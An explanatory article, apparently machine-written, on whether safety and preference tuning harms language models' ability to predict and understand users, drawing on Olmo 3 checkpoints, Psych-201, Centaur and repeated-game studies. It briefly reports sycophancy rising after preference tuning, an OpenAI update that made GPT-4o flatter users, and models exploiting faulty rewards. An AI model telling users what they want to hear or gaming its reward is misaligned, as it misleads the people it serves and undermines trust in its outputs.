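# Whether safety and preference tuning degrades language models' ability to model their users

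## Post-training, and four things meant by modeling a user

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, which are large language models trained on an enormous quantity of writing. Developers then train the base model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions, suits its users' tastes and refuses certain requests. This further training is called post-training, and the result is a post-trained model.

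Before seeing any evidence, one could expect post-training to make a model either worse or better at understanding the people it talks to. It draws the model away from the varied human writing it learned from, but it also rewards replies that suit the person asking. Asking whether post-training harms this understanding is also imprecise, because safety and preference tuning are two parts of a longer process, and "understanding the user" covers at least four abilities that do not necessarily improve or decline together.

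### How a base model becomes an assistant

The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. With the paper *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. This stage rewards the model only for assigning a high probability to the token that comes next, whether or not the text is rude or false.

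Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, which makes those answers more probable. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version built for everyday chat, contained about 2.15 million prompts, many with answers written by other language models. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, SFT mostly teaches the model to produce answers in the right format. Later reinforcement learning depends on this because it can only strengthen attempts the model already makes.

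Preference tuning comes next in the classic order. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains to earn high predicted scores. A penalty usually holds it near its starting point, so that what it maximizes is

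average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how much that movement costs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

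Both methods reward answers that a judge prefers, so they reward modeling the user accurately only to the extent that it helps produce such answers. The judge need not be the user, or even a person. About half of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs compare an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family, and the large model's answer is automatically labeled as the better one. A GPT model judged most of the rest. No human ranked the pairs in either group, which makes it harder to attribute a change in Olmo 3 to human approval.

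Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a check that a program can run. A mathematical answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and code has to pass tests. For instruction-following, the Olmo 3 team gave a reward of 1 only when the answer met every constraint in the prompt. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing RLVR over RLHF for a coding model: all the prompts allowed an unambiguous check, and a learned reward model would have added noise. The name RLVR can be misleading, though, because Olmo 3's last stage also includes open-ended chat. Another language model scores those responses between 0 and 1, which still involves some judgment of taste.

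Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to avoid certain claims, such as the claim that it is conscious. Olmo 3 has no separate safety-tuning stage. Three safety datasets supply about 5% of the SFT prompts and about 10% of the DPO prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, and the list of prompts for the final stage has no safety category.

The order of stages also varies. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that puts the learned-reward stage last, to shorten the time in which the model can learn to exploit a faulty reward. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work. Two models labeled "instruct" may therefore have been trained quite differently.

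### Stages and releases

People who worry about "successive rounds" of tuning may mean the stages of training a single model, from SFT through DPO to RLVR, or the successive versions of a product that a company releases.

Checkpoints from each stage let researchers study the stages directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example involving sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through RLVR. Because the checkpoints before and after DPO differ only by that stage, the increase came from DPO as the team ran it, with the data they used.

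Releases are harder to interpret. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update of April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, which suggests the five updates were more like alternative versions than successive rounds of training on one model, though OpenAI does not say so outright.

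Over longer spans, the base model also changes. A new generation may predict people better because its base model is better, even if its post-training does more damage. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, accounted for this in Alibaba's Qwen family by comparing each generation's post-trained models with that generation's base models.

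### The traveler who thinks she has time for dinner

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the four abilities. A traveler believes her flight leaves at six. The airline has moved it to four and sent a notice that she hasn't opened but her AI assistant can read. At three, she tells the assistant that her day has been dreadful and asks for a good restaurant near her hotel.

She will presumably go and eat, leave for the airport some time after four, and miss her plane. A model that gives this course of events a high probability has predicted her behavior. It may have done so without representing her thoughts at all, since people who ask for restaurants generally go to restaurants. A prediction is judged by how well it fits what people really do, including their mistakes, so a model that predicts she will act sensibly on the correct departure time does badly here.

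Attributing the false belief is different, because the model has to represent that she thinks the flight leaves at six when it leaves at four. Psychologists call the general capacity theory of mind. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) gives the classic definition, the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others in order to explain and anticipate behavior. It also retells the story behind the standard test. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, his mother moves it to a green one while he is out, and the child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look. Like Maxi, the traveler has a false belief, in her case about a departure time.

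A correct answer may not show that a model has theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) separates two standards that researchers often conflate. Under the first, a model has theory of mind if its answers match people's. Under the second, it must also reach those answers by the same kind of computation. A model that answers "six" because six is the only hour the traveler mentioned meets the first standard in this instance but fails the second. Flaws that allow this kind of shortcut are common in the tests.

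Modeling a user can also mean using knowledge of what she believes. A good assistant tells the traveler about the change before it says anything about restaurants, but an assistant may attribute the right belief to her and still fail to do this. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2, leading models of that year, tracked the beliefs of characters in social scenarios but struggled to choose actions based on those beliefs. An assistant could also save the traveler without attributing any belief to her, if its rules made it repeat the departure time in every message.

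The last is the response to her stress. "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting. There's a quiet bistro around the corner" is a kind reply, but it would make her miss her flight. "Your flight is at four. Leave now" would get her to the gate without acknowledging her dreadful day. Raters who score replies for warmth would probably favor the first, especially if they didn't know about the airline's notice.

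So a finding about one of these abilities does not carry over to the others. For example, preference tuning could make a model's replies warmer while its forecasts of behavior got worse.

### Compliance with whom?

Post-training also makes models more compliant, a similarly ambiguous term that can mean following the developer's rules or the user's instructions.

Developers write rules for their models and train the models on them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and conduct the company intends for its models. Anthropic calls it the final authority on these and gives it a crucial role in training. OpenAI lists agreement with its Model Spec among the signals it has considered for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's instruction-following reward, by contrast, checks only the constraints in the prompt. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it comply more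 with the developer and less with the user who makes them.

The two can also move in opposite directions without any conflict over harm. In the last stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the score on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit constraints, rose from 82.0 to 85.6, while the score on the team's safety tests fell from 89.9 to 87.6. Using a single word for both would have hidden these changes, though they are small and the second may be partly noise.

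A model can follow a user's instructions or a developer's rules without understanding the user. Suppose the traveler adds that she wants the name of a restaurant and nothing else. A bare name follows her instruction, and a reward that checks only that constraint would give it the maximum score. A model that follows its developer's rules will speak up if they require warning users of urgent matters, and keep quiet if they forbid any talk of bookings. The model may have represented her false belief equally well in all of these cases, so from a test based only on the reply, we could wrongly conclude that an obedient model had missed it.

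### Comparing a model with its own base

The cleanest way to find out what post-training changed is to give the same task to a base model and the post-trained model made from it. The two models in such a matched pair have the same architecture, size and pretraining text.

There is a practical obstacle. A base model continues text, and when it meets a question it may continue with more questions. Researchers often get around this by reading the model's probabilities directly instead of waiting for a reply. They might feed both models the traveler's story, followed by the words "She thinks that her flight leaves at", and look up the probability each gives to "six" and to "four". Kouwenhoven and colleagues do this with pairs of locations in false-belief stories, and the more probable location counts as the model's answer. Where an answer runs to several tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, its probability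 is the product of theirs, or in logarithms the sum:

log P(answer | text) = log P(t₁ | text) + log P(t₂ | text, t₁) + …

Kouwenhoven and colleagues add a correction so that a word does not get credit for being the beginning of a longer one.

To study prediction, Binz and colleagues apply the same calculation to transcripts of psychology experiments in which every human response is marked. They take the negative of the log-probability the model gave each response, then average these scores, so a lower average means better prediction. If a participant chose the left-hand option, the score for that response is 0.69 if the model gave the option a probability of 0.5, and 1.39 if it gave 0.25. For each experiment, they express the difference between the base and post-trained models as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

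This scoring is stricter than checking whether a model picks the likelier of two answers. A post-trained model that assigns very high probability to the likelier answer can still be penalized heavily whenever people choose the other one.

Post-trained models normally see their input wrapped in a chat format, which Binz and colleagues left out of their main comparison. They also ran the instruction-tuned models with the format, and those models fitted the human responses worse. The main comparison therefore gives the post-trained models the more favorable of the two settings.

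The method has two limits. It needs a public base model, and many important models have none. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B lacks one. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, went through pretraining and then "substantial post-training", but outsiders have no base version to compare it with. The method also suits the first two abilities better than the others, because warning the traveler and comforting her take a whole reply, and a base model has not been trained to give one.

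The most important limit is that the difference between the two checkpoints reflects everything that happened between them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues warn that their own comparisons show this cumulative effect, and the training stages vary by model: Llama 3's instruct models went through SFT and DPO, K2-V2's only through SFT, and Olmo's through SFT, DPO and RLVR. About 95% of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct have nothing to do with safety, so a lower score after post-training could come from the mathematics, the code or the habit of answering like an assistant. The Olmo 3 team also deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of base training, so comparing the two checkpoints misses any effect of that data.

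Checkpoints from each post-training stage help narrow down which stage caused a change. Olmo 3 and a few other open projects publish them, including the one described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). But a stage's effect depends on its data as well as its method, so a result for DPO in one model line may not hold in another. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much a model's answers to one prompt differ in meaning. In Olmo 3's Think line, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. Both lines used the same sequence of methods on different data, though the Instruct line also started its SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint.

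Isolating the effect of safety tuning requires training two models that differ in their safety data and in as little else as possible. Ettinger and colleagues did something close to this while choosing their data mixtures, when they compared a basic SFT mixture with and without added safety examples. With the safety examples, the Instruct recipe's benchmark average fell from 29.0 to 27.0, and its IFEval score fell from 61.7 to 56.0. For the Think recipe, which used a different basic mixture, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9 and IFEval rose from 35.7 to 40.9. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the rest of the recipe. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and instruction-following, but none tested whether the model could tell what another person believes.

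## Why tuning for approval could weaken or strengthen the modeling of people

Safety examples lowered the scores of one Olmo 3 recipe and raised those of another. Researchers call a loss like the first an alignment tax. The EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site, defines it as the extra cost of making an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that is competent and one that robustly tries to do what its developer wants. Developers can accept the tax, perhaps by agreeing with each other that all of them will, or look for methods that reduce it.

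*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested whether alignment makes language models less capable. Small models did worse on two Python coding tests when prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. There are two arguments that tuning for approval would weaken a model's ability to model people, and one that it would strengthen it.

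### Rewards tilt probabilities

RLHF trains a model for high reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the model that would do this perfectly:

tuned(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a complete answer to some prompt, base(y) is the probability of that answer before the reward training, and tuned(y) is its probability afterwards. The reward is a number from a reward model or an automatic check. Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The starting model has usually been through SFT already, so "base" here does not always mean a base model.

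To see where the formula comes from, write out the Kullback–Leibler distance in the training objective and collect the terms. The objective becomes

β log Z − β × (distance of the model in training from tuned).

Z does not depend on the model in training, so the total can rise only if the distance shrinks, and the distance is zero when the model matches the formula. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLVR and RLHF differ only in where the reward comes from, so the result covers both.

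Suppose people accept a certain offer 60% of the time, and the starting model assigns acceptance that same probability. Accepting earns a reward of 1, rejecting earns 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which raises them from 1.5 to about 11.1. The tuned model therefore assigns acceptance a probability of about 92%.

The tuned model still predicts that a person will accept, and it is still right 60% of the time. But its average log loss (the negative log-probability of what people really did) rises from 0.67 to 1.05. Nearly all of its loss comes from the 40% of people who refuse, because it gave refusal a probability of only 8%.

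Now suppose people accept 40% of the time, and the starting model again predicts this correctly. The same reward raises the prediction to 83%. The best guess changes from "reject" to "accept", which is wrong for most people, and the log loss rises from 0.67 to 1.14. At these settings, the tuned model predicts acceptance for any offer that the starting model gave more than about a 12% chance of being accepted.

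The 60% case shows sharpening, in which the model becomes overconfident in its existing best guess. The 40% case shows shift, in which the best guess moves to the answer the reward favors. Measuring how often the best guess is correct detects shift but misses sharpening. Sharpening is also easier to repair, since dividing the tuned model's log-odds by about 5.9 turns 92% back into 60%. Dividing cannot turn 83% back into 40%, because the result always stays above 50%.

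The size of the tilt depends heavily on β. The 60% prediction would rise only to 80% with β at 1, but would exceed 99.99% with β at 0.1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a β of 0.001 leaves effectively one answer. Without the penalty, the objective does not depend on the starting model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If one answer has the highest reward, the ideal model then gives only that answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

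Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, apply the formula to predicting human behavior. They argue that human raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so training on their ratings lowers the probability the model gives to behavior such as bluffing and retaliation, which people do engage in. They call the result a normative bias, meaning that the model predicts what people endorse instead of what they do.

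This argument depends on the reward consistently favoring one kind of human conduct over another, which it may not do. Korbak and colleagues report that in two early RLHF projects, annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. A reward for correct arithmetic has no bearing on offers. When two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the 60% prediction would stay at 60%.

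The argument also depends on training getting close to the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The 92% is therefore where training would end if it ran to completion, and a real model might stop well short of it. The formula also doesn't describe SFT, which uses no reward, though Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT reduced the diversity of Olmo 3's answers more than DPO did.

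The weakest premise is that the tilt carries over from replies to forecasts. Raters score what an assistant tells its user, but seldom its estimate of how likely a stranger is to take an offer. The formula also holds separately for each prompt, so it implies nothing about prompts not seen in training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise treats how a tuned model generalizes as a separate question from how much reward it earns. The tilt could still spread because the same network weights produce both replies and forecasts, or because a post-trained model might answer a question about other people as if it were about the assistant it has learned to play.

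Even if the tilt spreads, it need not do harm. Suppose people accept 90% of the time and the starting model puts the probability at 60%. Raising that estimate to 92% cuts the log loss from 0.55 to 0.33. Raters may also reward accurate forecasts when users ask for them. A tenant who wants to know whether her landlord will accept a lower rent needs an accurate forecast more than an agreeable one, although the rater may not know which forecast is accurate.

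### Talk of minds and reasoning about minds

In principle, the original knowledge can be recovered after a tilt. Anyone who knew the reward and β could divide the tuned odds by 7.39 and get the 60% back. The entanglement argument is about damage to the knowledge itself. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave reasons to expect such damage in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, but their own tests on three small models were evidence against it.

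Some safety tuning teaches a model not to claim consciousness or emotions, because such claims may reinforce delusional beliefs in susceptible users. But this training might change very little inside the model. The model could learn a stock denial for questions about its own feelings and handle every other mention of minds as before.

Kim and colleagues point out that in humans, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind. If the same holds for language models, training them not to do this suppresses part of an ability that developers want to keep. But the analogy is loose. In the false-belief test, a model can work out where Maxi thinks the chocolate is without taking a position on whether Maxi, or the model itself, is conscious. A chatbot's statement that it has feelings may also have little to do with how people notice their own.

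Tuning might also affect how a model reasons about people by changing its tendency to anthropomorphize, or attribute humanlike mental states to things that are not human. Some scholars regard anthropomorphism as an extension of theory of mind, so teaching a model that robots have no feelings might weaken the abilities it uses to reason about people. But an adult who stops believing that the sea is angry does not get worse at recognizing anger in people. Distinguishing things that have minds from things that don't might even be part of reasoning well about minds.

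These links are between concepts, or between abilities in people. They give reason to expect damage in a neural network only if the abilities share internal components there. Kim and colleagues appeal to polysemanticity, the tendency of a network to use the same components for several unrelated things. Changing one ability can then affect another, and they cite earlier work in which training models on narrow tasks led to broad misalignment.

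That work makes spillover plausible but doesn't show which abilities it will affect or whether it will weaken them. Most of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data had nothing to do with safety, and training on it might preserve any shared mechanisms that ordinary conversation also needs.

### Post-training as cooperative pressure

Tuning for approval could strengthen a model's ability to work out what people mean, because training on their ratings rewards that ability. A user who asks for "something quick for tonight" may mean a recipe, a film or a train, and an assistant that works out which will tend to get better ratings.

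Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compare instruction tuning with how people grow up. Human communication depends on a willingness to coordinate with the other person's perspective. Children are constantly rewarded for doing so and risk social exclusion if they don't. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that instruction tuning rewards similar cooperation and punishes its absence, which may improve a model's ability to coordinate with a user's perspective.

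They proposed this to explain the results of a study that compared 4 base models and 7 instruction-tuned models with 73 children aged 7 to 10 on three sets of tests. The tests covered false beliefs, non-literal language such as white lies and sarcasm, and beliefs about other people's beliefs. No base model reached the children's level overall, while several of the larger instruction-tuned models approached or passed it. GPT-4 scored highest by a wide margin.

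The comparison is weak evidence for the explanation, because most of the models were not matched pairs. GPT-4 was larger than any of the base models and had no counterpart among them. In the clearest matched pair, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model failed every question about what one character believes another believes. The test formats also differed, with instruction-tuned models answering questions and base models completing sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". One version of GPT-3 scored much lower in this study than in earlier work, and van Duijn and colleagues think this is probably because they asked it open questions, while the earlier work used sentence completion.

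Van Duijn and colleagues also suggest that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and learns to apply them appropriately through instruction tuning. If so, the base models may have had more social knowledge than their scores showed, and tuning may have raised the scores without adding to that knowledge. The children's scores may also have understated their ability. They were lower than expected on the false-belief tests, perhaps because the children had to read from a screen and type their answers.

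A more formal version of the argument comes from Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*. A pragmatic speaker chooses words by anticipating what the listener will take them to mean. A bounded one cannot consider every possible sentence, so it needs a base speaker to propose plausible ones and an internal model of the listener to judge them. If u is a possible utterance and z is what the speaker means to convey, then

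speaker(u) ∝ base speaker(u) × listener(z given u),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the last term is the estimated probability that the listener will infer z on hearing u.

The assistant aims to tell the traveler that her flight now leaves at four. The base speaker assigns most of its probability to restaurant suggestions, since those usually follow a request for a restaurant. But she is very unlikely to infer from the name of a bistro that her flight has moved. "Your flight is at four" has a low probability under the base speaker but scores far higher on the listener term, so it can score highest overall.

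Nguyen then sets the listener term proportional to exp(reward/β), which makes the equation the formula for the tuned model. The factor that distorted the forecast of the offer can therefore also serve as a model of the listener. The two readings are compatible because the listener model helps choose what to say to a person, while the forecast predicts what she will do.

Nguyen shows that any language model fits the framework, with the same network acting as both base speaker and listener, so the mathematics does not establish that a tuned model understands its listener. In RLHF, the reward model acts as the listener, and the finished assistant normally does not use it. The assistant keeps something closer to a store of replies and habits that scored well, and Nguyen himself compares the process to caching the results of slower reasoning. In terms of Hu and colleagues' distinction, the assistant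 may match the answers of a system that reasons about minds without carrying out the same computation.

A reward is also a poor model of a listener. As Nguyen points out, it estimates how well a reply serves one intention and leaves out everything else the listener might conclude. A traveler who is told about a quiet bistro around the corner may infer that she has time for dinner, and a single score for the reply does not represent that inference. Nguyen objects to using a reward to teach this kind of reasoning, but he accepts that a language model can learn it in other ways, for example by imitating written records of human thought.

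He also complains that the reward predicts only a person's immediate judgment. The traveler may give the bistro suggestion full marks at three o'clock, then miss her plane at four.

The premise that pleasing people requires understanding them is also open to doubt. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses an account of polite speech in which speakers trade off informational, social and presentational goals, and a high rating does not reveal which of these a reply served. Flattery can serve the social goal without much knowledge of the person, and the rise in sycophancy after DPO in Olmo 3 shows that preference tuning can reinforce agreement itself. The premise does not apply when the reward comes from a mathematics checker, because there is no listener to please.

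### What each argument predicts

If the tilt argument is right, post-trained models should be overconfident about what people will do, even when their best guesses are correct. Their wrong guesses should lean toward conduct that raters approve of, so they should do relatively well where people behave that way and badly where people bluff or take revenge. This pattern would help distinguish a tilt from general damage because, as Shapira and colleagues argue, a model that had simply lost ability should do worse everywhere. The harm should also appear mainly after the training stages that use rewards or preferences, and grow as β shrinks. The argument gives little reason to expect worse scores on false-belief tests, since raters have no obvious preference about which cupboard Maxi opens.

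The entanglement argument predicts losses on exactly those tests, caused by the part of training that teaches a model to deny having a mind. If two models differ only in whether they learned this denial, the one that did should be worse at working out what people believe. Removing the suppression should restore the ability. If a model lost mathematics and general knowledge to the same extent, the result would fit the argument poorly, because such widespread damage would need a broader explanation.

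Training that rewards cooperation should raise models' scores on belief tests and, above all, help them use their understanding of people's beliefs in conversation. Kouwenhoven and colleagues hypothesized that the benefit would be clearest in models trained to follow instructions and harder to predict in models trained to reason. They describe their answer as "nuanced". If a gain vanished when base and post-trained models were given the same wording and scored by the probabilities they assigned to each answer, it would suggest better test-taking rather than better modeling of people.

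The arguments concern different abilities, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another. Post-training could make an assistant more likely to warn the traveler about her flight but worse at predicting that she would have gone to dinner without the warning.

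## Predicting what people will do

Prediction is the easiest of the four abilities to check, because researchers can compare a forecast with what people then did. Two large studies from 2026 tested base models and their post-trained versions this way, and in both the base models usually predicted people better. The average decline in performance from post-training was small in one study and often large in the other, and the post-trained models did better on some tasks.

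### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues put out a public call for data from behavioral experiments and assembled the contributions into Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each entry is a plain-language transcript of one participant's whole session, with the instructions, what the participant saw, and every response. The tasks include gambles, memory tests, economic games, moral dilemmas and judgments about grammar. The team held back a tenth of the participants in each contributed dataset, up to 100 per dataset, for testing.

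One transcript comes from a word-recognition experiment in which the participant presses E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. This participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane". A model has to give that mistake some probability. Lower scores are better, and the model's score for the "seaplane" response is 2.3 if it gave E a 90% probability and 4.6 if it gave E 99%.

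The experiments covered models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. On average, instruction-tuned models fitted the human responses worse than their base models did, by d = 0.11. The gap was 0.14 for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. The base model fitted better in almost every direct comparison.

This reverses an earlier finding by some of the same researchers. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) had concluded that RLHF made models behave more like people.

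The loss appeared in every domain of Psych-201 and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models should do especially well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that further training pulls them away from it. They also suggest that base models may have picked up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from their writing, and that training for correct answers may overwrite these.

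Sharpening alone could have produced losses like these, but it would not have changed the models' top choices. Binz and colleagues therefore counted how often each model's top choice matched the participant's, using experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models matched participants less often, so some of their top choices had changed. This count doesn't show how much of the loss came from those changes. Rescaling the post-trained models' probabilities and scoring them again would help to show that.

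### How small the loss is

All three averages are below 0.2, the value of d that psychologists conventionally call small. If both models' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the base model will be better than a random score from the other model about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the models were equally good.

In the example of the offer that 60% of people accept, a model that put acceptance at about 73% would do worse than a correct forecast by d = 0.11, and one with the full tilt to 92% would do worse by about 0.44. This is only an illustration, because real experiments mix easy and hard responses, but it suggests a modest distortion rather than a collapse.

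However, d can make a loss look smaller than it is, because it divides by the spread of scores. That spread is wide partly because people are erratic, and even a perfect forecaster would score badly on many of their responses. A better measure is how much of the predictable part of behavior the post-trained models miss. Calculating it requires an estimate of the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given the randomness in people's answers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, estimate such ceilings with models trained on psychology experiments, but they trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the models' training data.

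The consistency of the loss is better evidence than its size. A difference this small in one pair of models could easily be due to chance in one training run, but chance would not favor the base model in almost every pair.

The loss has also grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models. Among instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the newer post-trained models aren't necessarily worse forecasters than the older ones. Binz and colleagues conclude that changes in post-training are widening the gap between models and human behavior. That is plausible, but the trend comes from one company that changed many things between generations, so the cause remains unclear.

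The team then gave the models personal information by placing a short interview before each transcript. In it, the participant stated their age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis or questionnaire answers on record. This barely changed the predictions, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02. The effect was just as negligible in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior. This may be because the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, which could be more informative than their age.

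Base models gained as little as instruction-tuned ones, so post-training did not cause this failure. But the result suggests that an assistant with a file of facts about its user may still be unable to predict what that user will do.

### Centaur

Further training can also improve prediction, depending on what it rewards. An overlapping team created Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, and the training rewarded the model only for predicting the human responses, not the text around them. On experiments in Psych-201 that were new to it, Centaur improved on the original Llama model by d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true average gain plausibly lies between about 0.08 and 0.48. Centaur is not an assistant, though, so its success doesn't show that one model can have both this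 gain and an assistant's usual skills.

Researchers disagree about how far Centaur's ability extends. In Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Binz describes it as a tool to "predict human behavior in any situation described in natural language". Oh and Gobet found narrower limits when they trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. All 14 predicted the behavior of new participants in familiar experiments better than Qwen3-14B, the best base model in the study, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201. Larger models did better on the unfamiliar experiments, with no sign of the gains leveling off, so Centaur may well generalize further than these models did.

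Critics also suspected that such models merely continue patterns in a participant's earlier key presses. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own models by removing parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When placeholders such as "a shape" replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got, the models did worse than chance, so they had been relying on the content of the experiment, as a participant would.

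*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's special training is necessary. Five leading general-purpose models, helped by retrieved material, came numerically close to Centaur's fit on one task with 300 human decisions. If that held across many tasks, models might keep the knowledge needed to predict people through post-training and need only the right material to use it. But the evidence is thin. The study estimated each probability by asking the model 150 times at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the counts are a poor guide to its probabilities. The paper treats the comparison with Centaur as descriptive.

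Models may also match people's responses to published materials because their training data included text about those materials. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The match between models' ratings and people's fell significantly, though by different amounts for different models. Many of the experiments in Psych-201 come from published studies. A base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining text, so exposure to those studies would probably raise both scores. It could still affect the gap between them if post-training changes how readily a model draws on that text.

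### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues found much larger differences. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In each of the persuasion game's 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer, who decides whether to trust the description. In the negotiation game, two players try to agree on the price of a single item, and either can leave to deal with another trader. The rest of the data came from ten-round versions of two classic matrix games, in which each player chooses between two actions and the payoffs depend on both choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither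 does than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The researchers gave each model the history of a game up to a decision and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what the players did. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, 0 is no linear relationship, and a negative value means the model tended to give higher probabilities to the choices people rejected.

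The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The table shows the count for each game, along with three kinds of decision where the result reversed.

| Decisions | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
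| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Many of these wins were large. In bargaining, predictions from the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had a correlation of 0.34 with people's decisions, compared with −0.10 for the Instruct version. The median gap in bargaining grew with model size, from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

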